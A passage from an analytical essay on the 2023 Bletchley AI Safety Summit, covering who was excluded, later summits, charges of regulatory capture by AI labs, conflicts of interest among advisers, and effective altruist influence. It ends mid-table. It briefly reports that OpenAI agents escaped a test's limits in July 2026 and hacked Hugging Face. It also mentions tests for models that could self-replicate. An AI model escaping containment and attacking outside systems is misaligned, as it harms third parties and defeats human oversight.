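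According to officials, participants also "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda. But the officials warned in their summary that a view in it might come from a single participant and that nobody had checked whether the participants shared a position. If the participants did broadly agree, a wider group of guests might not have rejected the summit's priorities. None of the six partners was a union or a rights group, and two of them, techUK and the Founders Forum, represent technology businesses and entrepreneurs.

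Emran Mian mentioned several of these partners to MPs on 8 November. Dawn Butler had asked about organisations that felt left out, but his "massively oversold" reply addressed the guests' interests rather than who was missing, and did not mention unions. He had a point about the guests' interests, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works mainly on extreme risks, had signed the joint statement calling for action on present harms.

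Michelle Donelan reported to the Commons the next day. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her calling the summit "a watershed moment". China had signed the declaration after sceptics predicted it would not, and companies had agreed to tests before release. She accepted that Britain would eventually have to legislate, but said a bill would take about a year and the next models were due within six months. She said the government had brought together "leaders, Ministers, developers, scientists and academics", but did not mention civil society, although Mian had told MPs the day before that its presence was "really important".

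No MP asked about the unions, but MPs raised two other absences. Labour's Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries, which he said were "bitterly disappointed", had no place at the summit. Donelan replied that it lasted only two days and focused on frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She said ministers had met the sector at separate roundtables and were working on a code of practice with it and AI companies. Two Scottish National Party MPs, Richard Thomson and Deidre Brock, complained that the government had left out the devolved administrations, which run many public services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Donelan answered that AI was not a devolved matter and that the UK Government had represented the people of Scotland.

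Her point about time only partly answers the criticism, because a meeting's length limits its agenda more than its guest list. Brennan's complaint also shows that the groups that had signed the letter were not the only ones excluded.

### A good start, or nothing at all

Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit more strongly than ministers did. "The alternative was not a better event – the alternative was nothing at all," he said. He feared repeating the previous generation's mistake of becoming dependent on technology built without security in mind. He said he was not a "doomer", and he wanted later meetings to broaden the conversation and avoid capture by the technology giants.

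Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, offered a more qualified defence for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Writing a week before the summit, he acknowledged the criticism of its "narrow cast list" but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. He also thought Sunak was right to seek international agreement on a technology that crosses borders, and to understand it before regulating it. His doubts were mostly about whether Britain could lead other countries before settling its domestic policy, and about the lack of a plan for economic and social resilience.

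Martin's argument is a good answer to people who wish the summit had not happened. Clifford said officials organised it in about ten weeks, and a much wider agenda might have made agreement harder. But a few union delegates seem unlikely to have stopped 28 countries from signing a non-binding declaration. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, was among those who told Computer Weekly they wanted unions more involved in future.

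### The People's Panel on AI

A series of public events called the AI Fringe ran in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. It was partly a response to the summit's narrow membership but hardly a protest. Its organisers described it as a complement to the summit, and its partners included Google DeepMind and Barclays as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Connected by Data used the Fringe to try out the kind of public involvement it wanted. Its *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a panel planned for 12 members of the public, of whom 11 took part. The Sortition Foundation, which chooses people for citizens' assemblies by lot, selected them to reflect the population in characteristics such as age, ethnicity, the deprivation of their area and familiarity with AI. They included retired engineers, carers and civil servants. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions, talked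 to experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream, then worked out a joint position with help from professional facilitators.

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists their seven recommendations, which were, in brief:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and poorer countries.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
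3. Public education about AI's risks and opportunities.
4. Training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps with employers contributing to the cost.
5. A continuing national conversation, including keeping the panel itself.
6. Inclusive collaboration to make AI serve human needs.
7. Transparency, for example through a "black box" recorder that investigators could open when something goes wrong.

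The panel did not regard extreme risks as a distraction. Its members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of safety. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists and the current harms of social media, as well as practical ways to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". If they were at all typical, a more representative summit might have widened the agenda without dropping the government's main concern.

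The panel's eleven members, all from England, were too few to show what the country thinks, and the organisers accepted that no one group could speak for the whole public. The members had just spent four days on a citizens' panel run by a group that campaigns for citizen involvement, so it is unsurprising that they recommended more of it. A more interesting finding is that they became less fearful and more hopeful as they learned about the limits of current AI, though the evidence for this comes from the organisers.

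Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the panel that "we haven't heard enough from the people". Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024) reports that the panel's recommendations were taken to a techUK conference and that members spoke at events on AI in education. These events gave the panel an audience but no power over policy. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, cited in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

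### Paris and Delhi

After the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, civil society groups were still asking for wider participation by workers and the public. The Paris summit of February 2025 partly met that demand. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists the future of work as one of the summit's five work streams. Unions also took part, which was a clear improvement on Bletchley. They included the ITUC, which had signed the 2023 letter. Scoop's *AI Action Summit* reports that the ITUC's deputy general secretary, Eric Manzi, told the meeting that workers needed protection and a say in decisions.

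The gain for civil society was less certain. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) includes civil society among participants from more than 100 countries. But *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, describes a noticeable lack of civil society organisations, especially from Latin America. The free-expression group Article 19, another signatory of the 2023 letter, thought the summit had amplified industry and sidelined critical voices. It blamed barriers including cost and opaque procedures.

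The Delhi summit in February 2026 was far larger. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) put participation at 600,000 and report criticism of corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society. Chinasa Okolo had attended Bletchley and signed the joint statement there. Amnesty International said in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start".

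That judgement may be too sweeping. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that the Delhi summit gave civil society groups and researchers from poorer countries new ways to take part, but that their power over agendas and outcomes remained limited. Chief executives had their own roundtable with government leaders, while unions and rights groups had no equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* links the sparse attendance of Indian civil society groups to growing restrictions on them.

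Unlike the Bletchley summit, the Paris and Delhi summits did not centre on extreme risk, yet rights groups complained about all three. A focus on extinction therefore cannot be the main reason these summits gave civil society so little power. Governments also wanted investment and cooperation from the companies, which gave them a reason to favour business whatever the topic.

Larger summits did not have more influence either. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, looking back in 2026, calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but argues that it came closest to securing concrete commitments and brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics. But those commitments were fragile. When Butler asked Clifford about the companies' promise to let governments test their models, he said that it was not a law and that in theory the companies could "walk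 away from it tomorrow".

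## The charge that AI companies shaped the agenda

The nine companies that promised governments early access to their models gave up very little, because they could withdraw at any time. Some critics thought the rest of the agenda suited the companies just as well. They suspected that the frontier labs had steered Sunak towards focusing on a danger that made their products sound powerful, without interfering with their business.

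The usual term for this charge is regulatory capture, but influence alone does not amount to it. Companies lobby governments all the time, and ministers who want to test a model have to talk to the people who built it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to outcomes against the public interest. The paper is about the United States and draws on interviews with 17 experts. By its definition, a critic of the British government has to show that companies changed its policy and that the change harmed the public.

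Critics made at least four accusations under this heading, and each needs its own evidence.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies talked up extinction to draw scrutiny away from their present conduct | Internal messages showing that motive, or a record of warning about extinction while lobbying against rules on existing products |
| Companies wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals | A proposed rule that small firms would struggle to meet, large firms lobbying for it, and ministers adopting it |
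| The government depended on companies for expertise and access | Terms that a company could dictate or withdraw, and decisions that ministers softened to keep its goodwill |
| Individuals had conflicts of interest | Investments or job prospects that a person's official decisions could have improved |

Advisers can depend on AI companies or have conflicts of interest without acting in bad faith. An adviser who sincerely feared human extinction could still rely on the labs for information or own shares in one.

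### Market power and the Royal Society panel

A panel met at the Royal Society on 25 October 2023 to discuss what the summit was leaving out, the day before Sunak gave his speech on AI there. Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, warned that companies could use AI to build the monopolies of the future, and that a few firms might dictate terms to the rest of the economy. She said questions like these "aren't on the table at the summit".

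Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, agreed that the government was concentrating on "a small basket of speculative risks". He thought the risk of a collapse in competition got too little attention. The digital economy already had only one search engine, two or three social media platforms and three or four cloud computing providers, and he feared that the same would happen with AI.

In the remarks Computer Weekly reported, both speakers complained about an omission that happened to suit the largest companies, but neither accused the labs of writing the agenda. Such an omission can have an innocent cause. The government's discussion paper on frontier AI did list concentrated market power among the risks. Matt Clifford told MPs after the summit that the subject had come up a lot there, as part of a broader question about "AI takers and AI makers". He asked, without offering an answer,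 whether it was right for so few companies to control such powerful models and, if not, what governments should do about it.

Ministers were also addressing competition separately, through a bill then before Parliament to strengthen the Competition and Markets Authority's powers over digital markets. The regulator had already published an initial report on foundation models. The bill became law in May 2024. Sunak's government thus gave a regulator new powers over some of the world's biggest technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those companies controlled its policy in general. They could still have influenced its policy on AI safety.

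### Start-ups and open models

In *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues*, Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare start-up Oxford Immune Algorithmics, suspects that chief executives with money in large language models influenced the government's focus on frontier AI. He did not want the summit to be a platform for corporations with "a specific agenda and narrative around their commercial interests". The article also reports a harsher accusation, that technology bosses exaggerate future risks to conceal the problems they are already causing, without naming anyone who made it.

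Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, said the summit's priorities were like a start-up "worrying about its IPO price before it's raised seed funding". She told Tech Monitor that Britain needed bigger research budgets and sovereign funds for strategic projects. Her advice may be good, but following it would also bring public money to the kind of company her firm invests in.

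Developers of open models had a more specific fear, that safety rules could favour OpenAI over its open-source rivals even if the officials who wrote them did not intend this. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can do any of this once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. A rule that made developers responsible for whatever people did with their models would be expensive for a closed lab, but an open project might find it impossible to obey.

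Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published as the summit approached, accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but argued that proprietary models carried the same risk and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

On 29 October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. DailyAI quoted his warning that if regulators eliminated open-source AI, a few companies on America's West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". In The Decoder's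 *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributes calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that think only they can be trusted with AI.

Meta is itself a very large West Coast company. It gave away its Llama models, so a restriction on open publication would have hurt it more than OpenAI, which sold access to a closed model. Stability AI also published models openly, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, supported the summit as a chance to make AI benefit "all, not just big tech". The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023), a news agency report from the month after the summit, describes technology leaders on both sides of this divide lobbying for rules that would favour them. LeCun's commercial interest does not make him wrong about the effects of regulation, but it does make his accusation weak evidence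 that his competitors had a hidden motive.

The evidence that labs raised extinction as a diversion is weaker still. The Department for Work and Pensions and Uber ran some of the best-documented harmful systems in Britain, and the frontier labs had no need to distract anyone from those. The labs did have reasons to avoid questions about data labellers' pay and about training models on other people's creative work, but none of these critics produced a document or a witness showing that a lab promoted fear of extinction for that purpose. Hinton and Bengio gave the same warning without running a frontier lab, so a company could have exploited their alarm without inventing it.

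*The AI Safety Summit was a success*, an opinion article UKTN published after the event, urges readers to take industry leaders at their word and to imagine that tobacco executives had been as open about the dangers of smoking. The comparison is somewhat generous to the AI companies, because a tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes kill gives customers a reason to stop buying them, whereas an AI executive who says that the next model may be dangerously capable is also advertising its capability to investors. This is a risky way to advertise, though, since it gives governments a reason to intervene.

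### "Pull up the drawbridge"

When Clifford announced the summit's size in early October, he denied that it would help the technology giants "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He said he knew the risk and was trying to achieve the opposite. He said companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus "should be free to innovate".

On 8 November, Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether safety checks might cost so much that only big developers could afford them. Clifford called that "a huge risk" and said it was why the government wanted testing to happen "at the model layer". Under that approach, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would pay to make a model safe, and a small firm could then build a product on it without repeating the work. Clifford said the firms giving access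 to their models were "seven very large corporations". He accepted that some criticisms of how closely governments had to work with big companies were reasonable, but he rejected the description "regulatory capture".

Nine companies had signed, including Mistral, a young French firm that published open models. Earlier in the hearing, Clifford had described it as an important voice to have at the table. He also listed open source among the questions delegates had found hardest to agree on. Bletchley did not turn governments against open models, if that was what the labs had hoped for.

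Clifford's reply is convincing for start-ups that buy access to someone else's model, the kind his own firm mostly helps to create. It is less convincing for anyone who wants to build a rival model. Clifford told Fletcher that small firms would not do this because it cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he was probably right about nearly all of them. But that means small firms can innovate only as customers of a few labs, which is close to the future Neff and Brooks warned about.

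The testing itself gave officials a better argument, because companies were no longer simply "marking their own homework". Emran Mian gave MPs two reasons for doubting companies' own tests: the rush to market and the problem of assessing oneself. Clifford illustrated the first with OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. For its next model, every month of testing would delay its first customers, so the company would be much more tempted to cut testing short. Private companies also lacked the secret intelligence needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

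The UK government hired scientists who could find faults in the labs' models. If it had simply wanted to please the labs, it could have left them to do their own testing. But the agreement was weak because it gave no government the power to stop a release, whatever its scientists found.

### More regulation or less

In 2023 the British government chose voluntary promises from companies and planned no AI law. This approach suits a company that wants to be left alone. A company trying to keep out competitors would instead benefit from strict rules that only it could afford to follow.

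Britain imposed no new burden on anyone, so it is hard to argue that the labs used it to burden their rivals. The outcome better fits a company that wanted to avoid regulation. But ministers had announced their reluctance to legislate in March, before Sunak met the three lab heads, and they had their own reasons. They wanted AI investment, and in October Sunak asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The labs may well have been pleased with this policy, but there is little sign that they had to argue for it.

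If critics count strict rules as evidence of capture because they hurt start-ups, and weak rules because they spare the labs, nothing a minister does could count against the accusation. A more careful critic might say that the labs wanted to look responsible while giving up little. They could sit beside the prime minister, sign an agreement on testing and perhaps make a law seem less urgent. That account is consistent with everything the companies did at Bletchley. It would amount to capture only if ministers kept the agreement voluntary because the companies wanted them to, and nobody has shown that this was their reason.

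By the summer of 2026 the heads of leading labs were asking for stricter rules, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes. On 14 July Hassabis suggested an American standards body, paid for by the industry and overseen by the federal government, which would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might become binding. On 27 July Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips. Between those dates, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter in favour of open models, with support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. LeCun's division between open and closed companies had become much less clear, because Google supported the letter just after Hassabis, its own AI chief, had proposed the standards body.

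The charge resurfaced in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would require outside testing of frontier labs' models, and Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture". The charge is more plausible against a certification scheme than it was against Bletchley, because certification could keep small developers out of the market. However, these proposals are for American law and were made when models were far more capable than in 2023, so they are poor evidence of what the labs wanted from Sunak.

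### Depending on the labs for access

The taskforce could not study an unreleased model unless its maker agreed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised it access in summer 2023, and Clifford described the agreements as "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets involved. Officials had not asked for the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let someone run a full copy of it. Clifford said they did not need the weights because the purpose was to test each model in the form the public would use. Officials did win a concession from the companies, a promise not to use the testers' questions in future versions. The taskforce also recruited some of its experts from the industry.

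An organisation in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. It is not known whether the organisation softened any findings in 2023, partly because it kept its most sensitive tests secret.

The British institute's access to new models proved insecure in 2026. In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model specialised in cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only selected American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model at around the same time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes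 fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

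The critics of 2023 were right that Britain's testing depended on cooperation it could not compel. They had mostly blamed the companies, but in September 2026 the pressure came at least partly from the American government. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but such a law would have been of limited help because Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there.

By then, MPs were questioning the voluntary approach for another reason. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Almost three years after Bletchley, Britain was still relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, Greg Clark's successor as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether these commitments were still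 sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory ones.

### Hogarth's and Clifford's investments

Ian Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, four of these companies fell directly within the taskforce's work, namely Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in all but Stability AI, and arranged to receive no personal gain from that stake. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, though officials had not considered it a conflict.

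Officials fixed the sale price of his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if he sold them later, so he could not profit from the taskforce's work or from the boom that followed. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since then, so the condition may have cost him a great deal of money. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but took no part in its decisions on companies within the taskforce's scope.

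These measures address Hogarth's finances better than his outlook, since an investor who has spent years with AI founders may still share their assumptions after selling all his stakes. But his investments did not all stand to gain from the same policy. Conjecture worked on AI safety and Lakera sold security software for AI systems, so both might have gained from greater alarm about AI, while Stability AI's head of policy was complaining that there was too much alarm. Hogarth had also publicly attacked the race between AI labs two months before his appointment, when he still owned a stake in one of them.

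Clifford's case is harder to judge because less is public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates from February 2025, more than a year after the summit. It lists several dozen direct investments, mostly in start-ups, and none in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One investment is in Helsing, the defence company on the summit's guest list. It does not show when he bought the shares, and nothing suggests that he arranged Helsing's invitation.

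Clifford had also invested in Plural and held shares in Phasecraft, a company that Hogarth chairs. He declared that a relative had been a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been seconded to the technology department.

Clifford's main interest was his own company, Entrepreneur First. When an MP asked why he was not staying on to work for the AI Safety Institute, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". Entrepreneur First makes money when new technology companies succeed, which gave him a reason to want light rules for start-ups and good access to the big labs' models. The summit's approach offered start-ups both. This possible conflict of interest would have led him to oppose rules that burdened small firms, the opposite of what LeCun feared.

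The declaration sets detailed conditions for Clifford's later post as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. In that role he could not make new AI investments and had to sell his stake in Faculty. The declaration contains no equivalent conditions for his work on the summit. It also covers what he owned but not who had invested in his firm, so it does not show whether people from the frontier labs had a financial connection with him.

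### Sunak and Clifford go to work for the labs

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Former ministers have to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before accepting such jobs. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post reports Sunak's account that the company had approached him after he stood down as Conservative leader, and that he would advise on economics and geopolitics and have no contact with the British government. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up.

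The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office. He had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable with lab heads in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. But the committee noted that he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office. As an MP, he was also separately banned from paid lobbying. Free Malaysia Today's *UK’s ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025) reports that the committee also advised him not to lobby for Microsoft, and that his salary there would go to the same charity.

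Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, had joined Anthropic earlier that year. He too had been in the room in May 2023, though he said he was only observing and did not speak to anyone from the company. In a separate *Advice Letter* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments judged that there was limited risk of the job looking like a reward. He had answered an advertisement, and the Cabinet Office confirmed that he had made no decisions about Anthropic. The committee was more worried that he might use his contacts to help the company win government contracts.

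Clifford's move caused more trouble because he still held a public post. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious science, including AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Anthropic replied that he would take no part in ARIA's decisions about the company (MLex, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*), but he resigned within days.

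*The Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced Clifford out of ARIA (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*), but Clifford said that nobody had asked him to go and that he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. The science minister, McDonald (2026), revealed in a letter to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with Clifford in August. McDonald let him stay until 6 November on condition that ARIA agreed no partnerships with Anthropic before then.

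In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) argues that British start-ups now have to compete with a lobbyist who has every senior politician's mobile number, and who got those numbers by acting as the start-ups' champion. This is a strong objection to the arrangement in 2026, but it is much weaker as evidence about 2023. Companies hire former officials for their knowledge of how governments work, and Anthropic would have had the same reason to want Clifford if he had organised a summit about biased algorithms. To connect the job with the summit, a critic would need signs that he expected something from Anthropic at the time, or that he favoured it over its competitors.

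The officials' assessment in August did not look for such signs, because it concerned his position at ARIA. The committee did consider Sunak's time in office, but it relied largely on what he and the Cabinet Office told it. AI policymakers may also have had an incentive that no inquiry into individual decisions would find. If they know that the labs are likely to be hiring when they leave government, they have a reason not to antagonise them, even if nobody promises them anything.

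## The charge that effective altruists shaped the agenda

Other critics worried more about the beliefs of the government's advisers than about their possible earnings. In an October 2023 report on the Frontier AI Taskforce, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, attributed the government's interest in extinction to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted that month that Politico had recently been tracking the influence of groups linked to the movement on AI policy in Britain and America. Effective altruism already had a poor reputation, mostly because of a fraud unrelated to AI.

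### A charity movement turns to AI

Effective altruism began as an argument about charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The movement compares causes by their importance (how big the problem is), tractability (whether anyone can do much about it) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how this test led early members to cheap, proven remedies such as mosquito nets and deworming pills.

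The same test can lead effective altruists to prioritise AI risk. Extinction is about as important as a problem can get, and for years hardly anyone worked on preventing AI from causing it. The case is weakest on tractability, because AI risk has no proven remedy comparable to mosquito nets for malaria, but supporters think research and policy could reduce the danger.

Longtermism makes the case for reducing extinction risk much stronger. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Including a trillion people who might live in the future raises that figure to about a million. Critics object in particular to counting future people in this way. But 8,000 lives is already a great many if the project is cheap, so someone can give priority to AI risk without being a longtermist.

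Effective altruists themselves disagree about longtermism. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work first inspired the movement, doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, quotes him as arguing that helping people out of poverty is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future. One effective altruist, who still gave mostly to malaria charities, told Taillandier and colleagues that longtermists' expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

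The movement also funds causes other than AI. Its largest funder by far is Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Of the $2.3 billion it had granted by April 2023, nearly half went to global health and development and $280 million, about an eighth, went to work on AI. These figures come from a critic, Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*.

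### The collapse of FTX

In 2012 MacAskill advised Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried later ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became one of the movement's biggest donors. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* lists some of the sums that FTX's charitable fund committed to the movement's institutions, including $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism.

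FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the next month, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit. He had admitted to a journalist that "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". *Time* reported that several leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, had received repeated warnings about his dishonest and negligent behaviour, though not about specific crimes.

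This was a good reason to doubt those leaders' judgement of a donor, and perhaps their judgement in general. It was not evidence for or against the claim that AI is dangerous, but the scandal drew attention to the movement's other activities. A month after the bankruptcy, Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems".

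### Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

The Citizens' report examines four people. It includes Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio mainly because of money from technology companies or their founders. The case about effective altruism rests on the other two, Paul Christiano and David Krueger.

Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The Citizens described him as "deeply embedded" in effective altruism and pointed to overlapping professional and personal relationships. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC.

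Some of this was already public, because Open Philanthropy had disclosed its relationships with OpenAI's staff on a page that The Citizens linked to. The 2017 grant is a fair reason to question how a foundation spent its own money, but it has little bearing on British policy six years later. It would matter more if Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI while advising a body that tested the company's models, but The Citizens could not find out whether he did.

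Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a shorter version of the investigation, reports that the technology department did not answer that question. The taskforce had promised that every appointment would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Officials did not explain what this meant in practice or respond to a general request for comment. Neither version includes a reply from Christiano or Krueger, or mentions asking them for one.

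The taskforce was also working with ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, which had checked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning signs that a model could copy itself, obtain resources and keep going without human help. The taskforce was therefore taking advice from Christiano while working with his own organisation. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, which would exist whatever ARC tested. The taskforce did not disclose in its progress report whether Christiano had any part in choosing ARC Evals. It may have had few alternatives, since hardly anyone else had run this kind of test on unreleased models.

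Byline Times adds that Christiano was a director of Ought, a research organisation that received $5 million from FTX's fund in 2022. This comes close to guilt by association, because the article does not suggest that he knew of the fraud or that Ought had any role in the taskforce.

He faced suspicion again when he joined the American AI Safety Institute in Washington. The Daily Beast treated such appointments as part of a wider pattern of effective altruist influence on the American government. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will not take part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluating any model. The Foundation calls its new board member "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. His new post makes the unanswered question of 2023 seem more reasonable, though it does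 not show what the answer would have been.

### David Krueger's grants

Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on alignment, was not on the advisory board. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* describes his role as consultative, helping to scope the taskforce's research before the summit.

The Citizens listed five grants to Krueger from bodies linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave $1 million and $250,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Byline Times rounded the $2.34 million total to $2.3 million and wrote that Krueger had "personally received" it.

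The sum is right, but the description is misleading for at least two of the grants. According to Open Philanthropy, the $250,000 went to the University of Cambridge over four years to support Krueger's machine learning research. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* shows that the $200,000 was for computing equipment. His research group had fewer than two graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) per member, and none was state of the art. The purpose of the remaining $1.89 million is less clear. Grants to academics usually pay for students, staff and equipment, so much of it was probably for research too, but The Citizens did not say what any of the five grants was for.

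Research funding can still influence a scientist. A professor who needs money for the next cohort of students has a reason to keep the funder happy, and that reason arguably lasts longer than one created by a single payment. But readers who know that some of the $2.3 million bought processors for Krueger's students will judge him very differently than if they thought he had kept the money himself.

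### From ties to influence

A researcher can share a funder's view without taking its instructions. A doctor whose laboratory depends on a cancer charity probably thought cancer deserved more money even before applying for the grant. To show influence on policy, The Citizens would have needed evidence such as a memo from Christiano that ministers followed against other advice. It instead asked questions, such as why the taskforce had not chosen experts "with a different outlook".

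The full advisory board partly answers that question. When the taskforce announced the board in September 2023, it had seven members.

| Board member | Position in 2023 | Ties that The Citizens raised |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Head of the Mila AI institute in Quebec | Google's gifts to Mila, and a software company |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of ARC | Effective altruism and OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First | Investment in his firm by DeepMind's founders |
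| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser | None |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | None |
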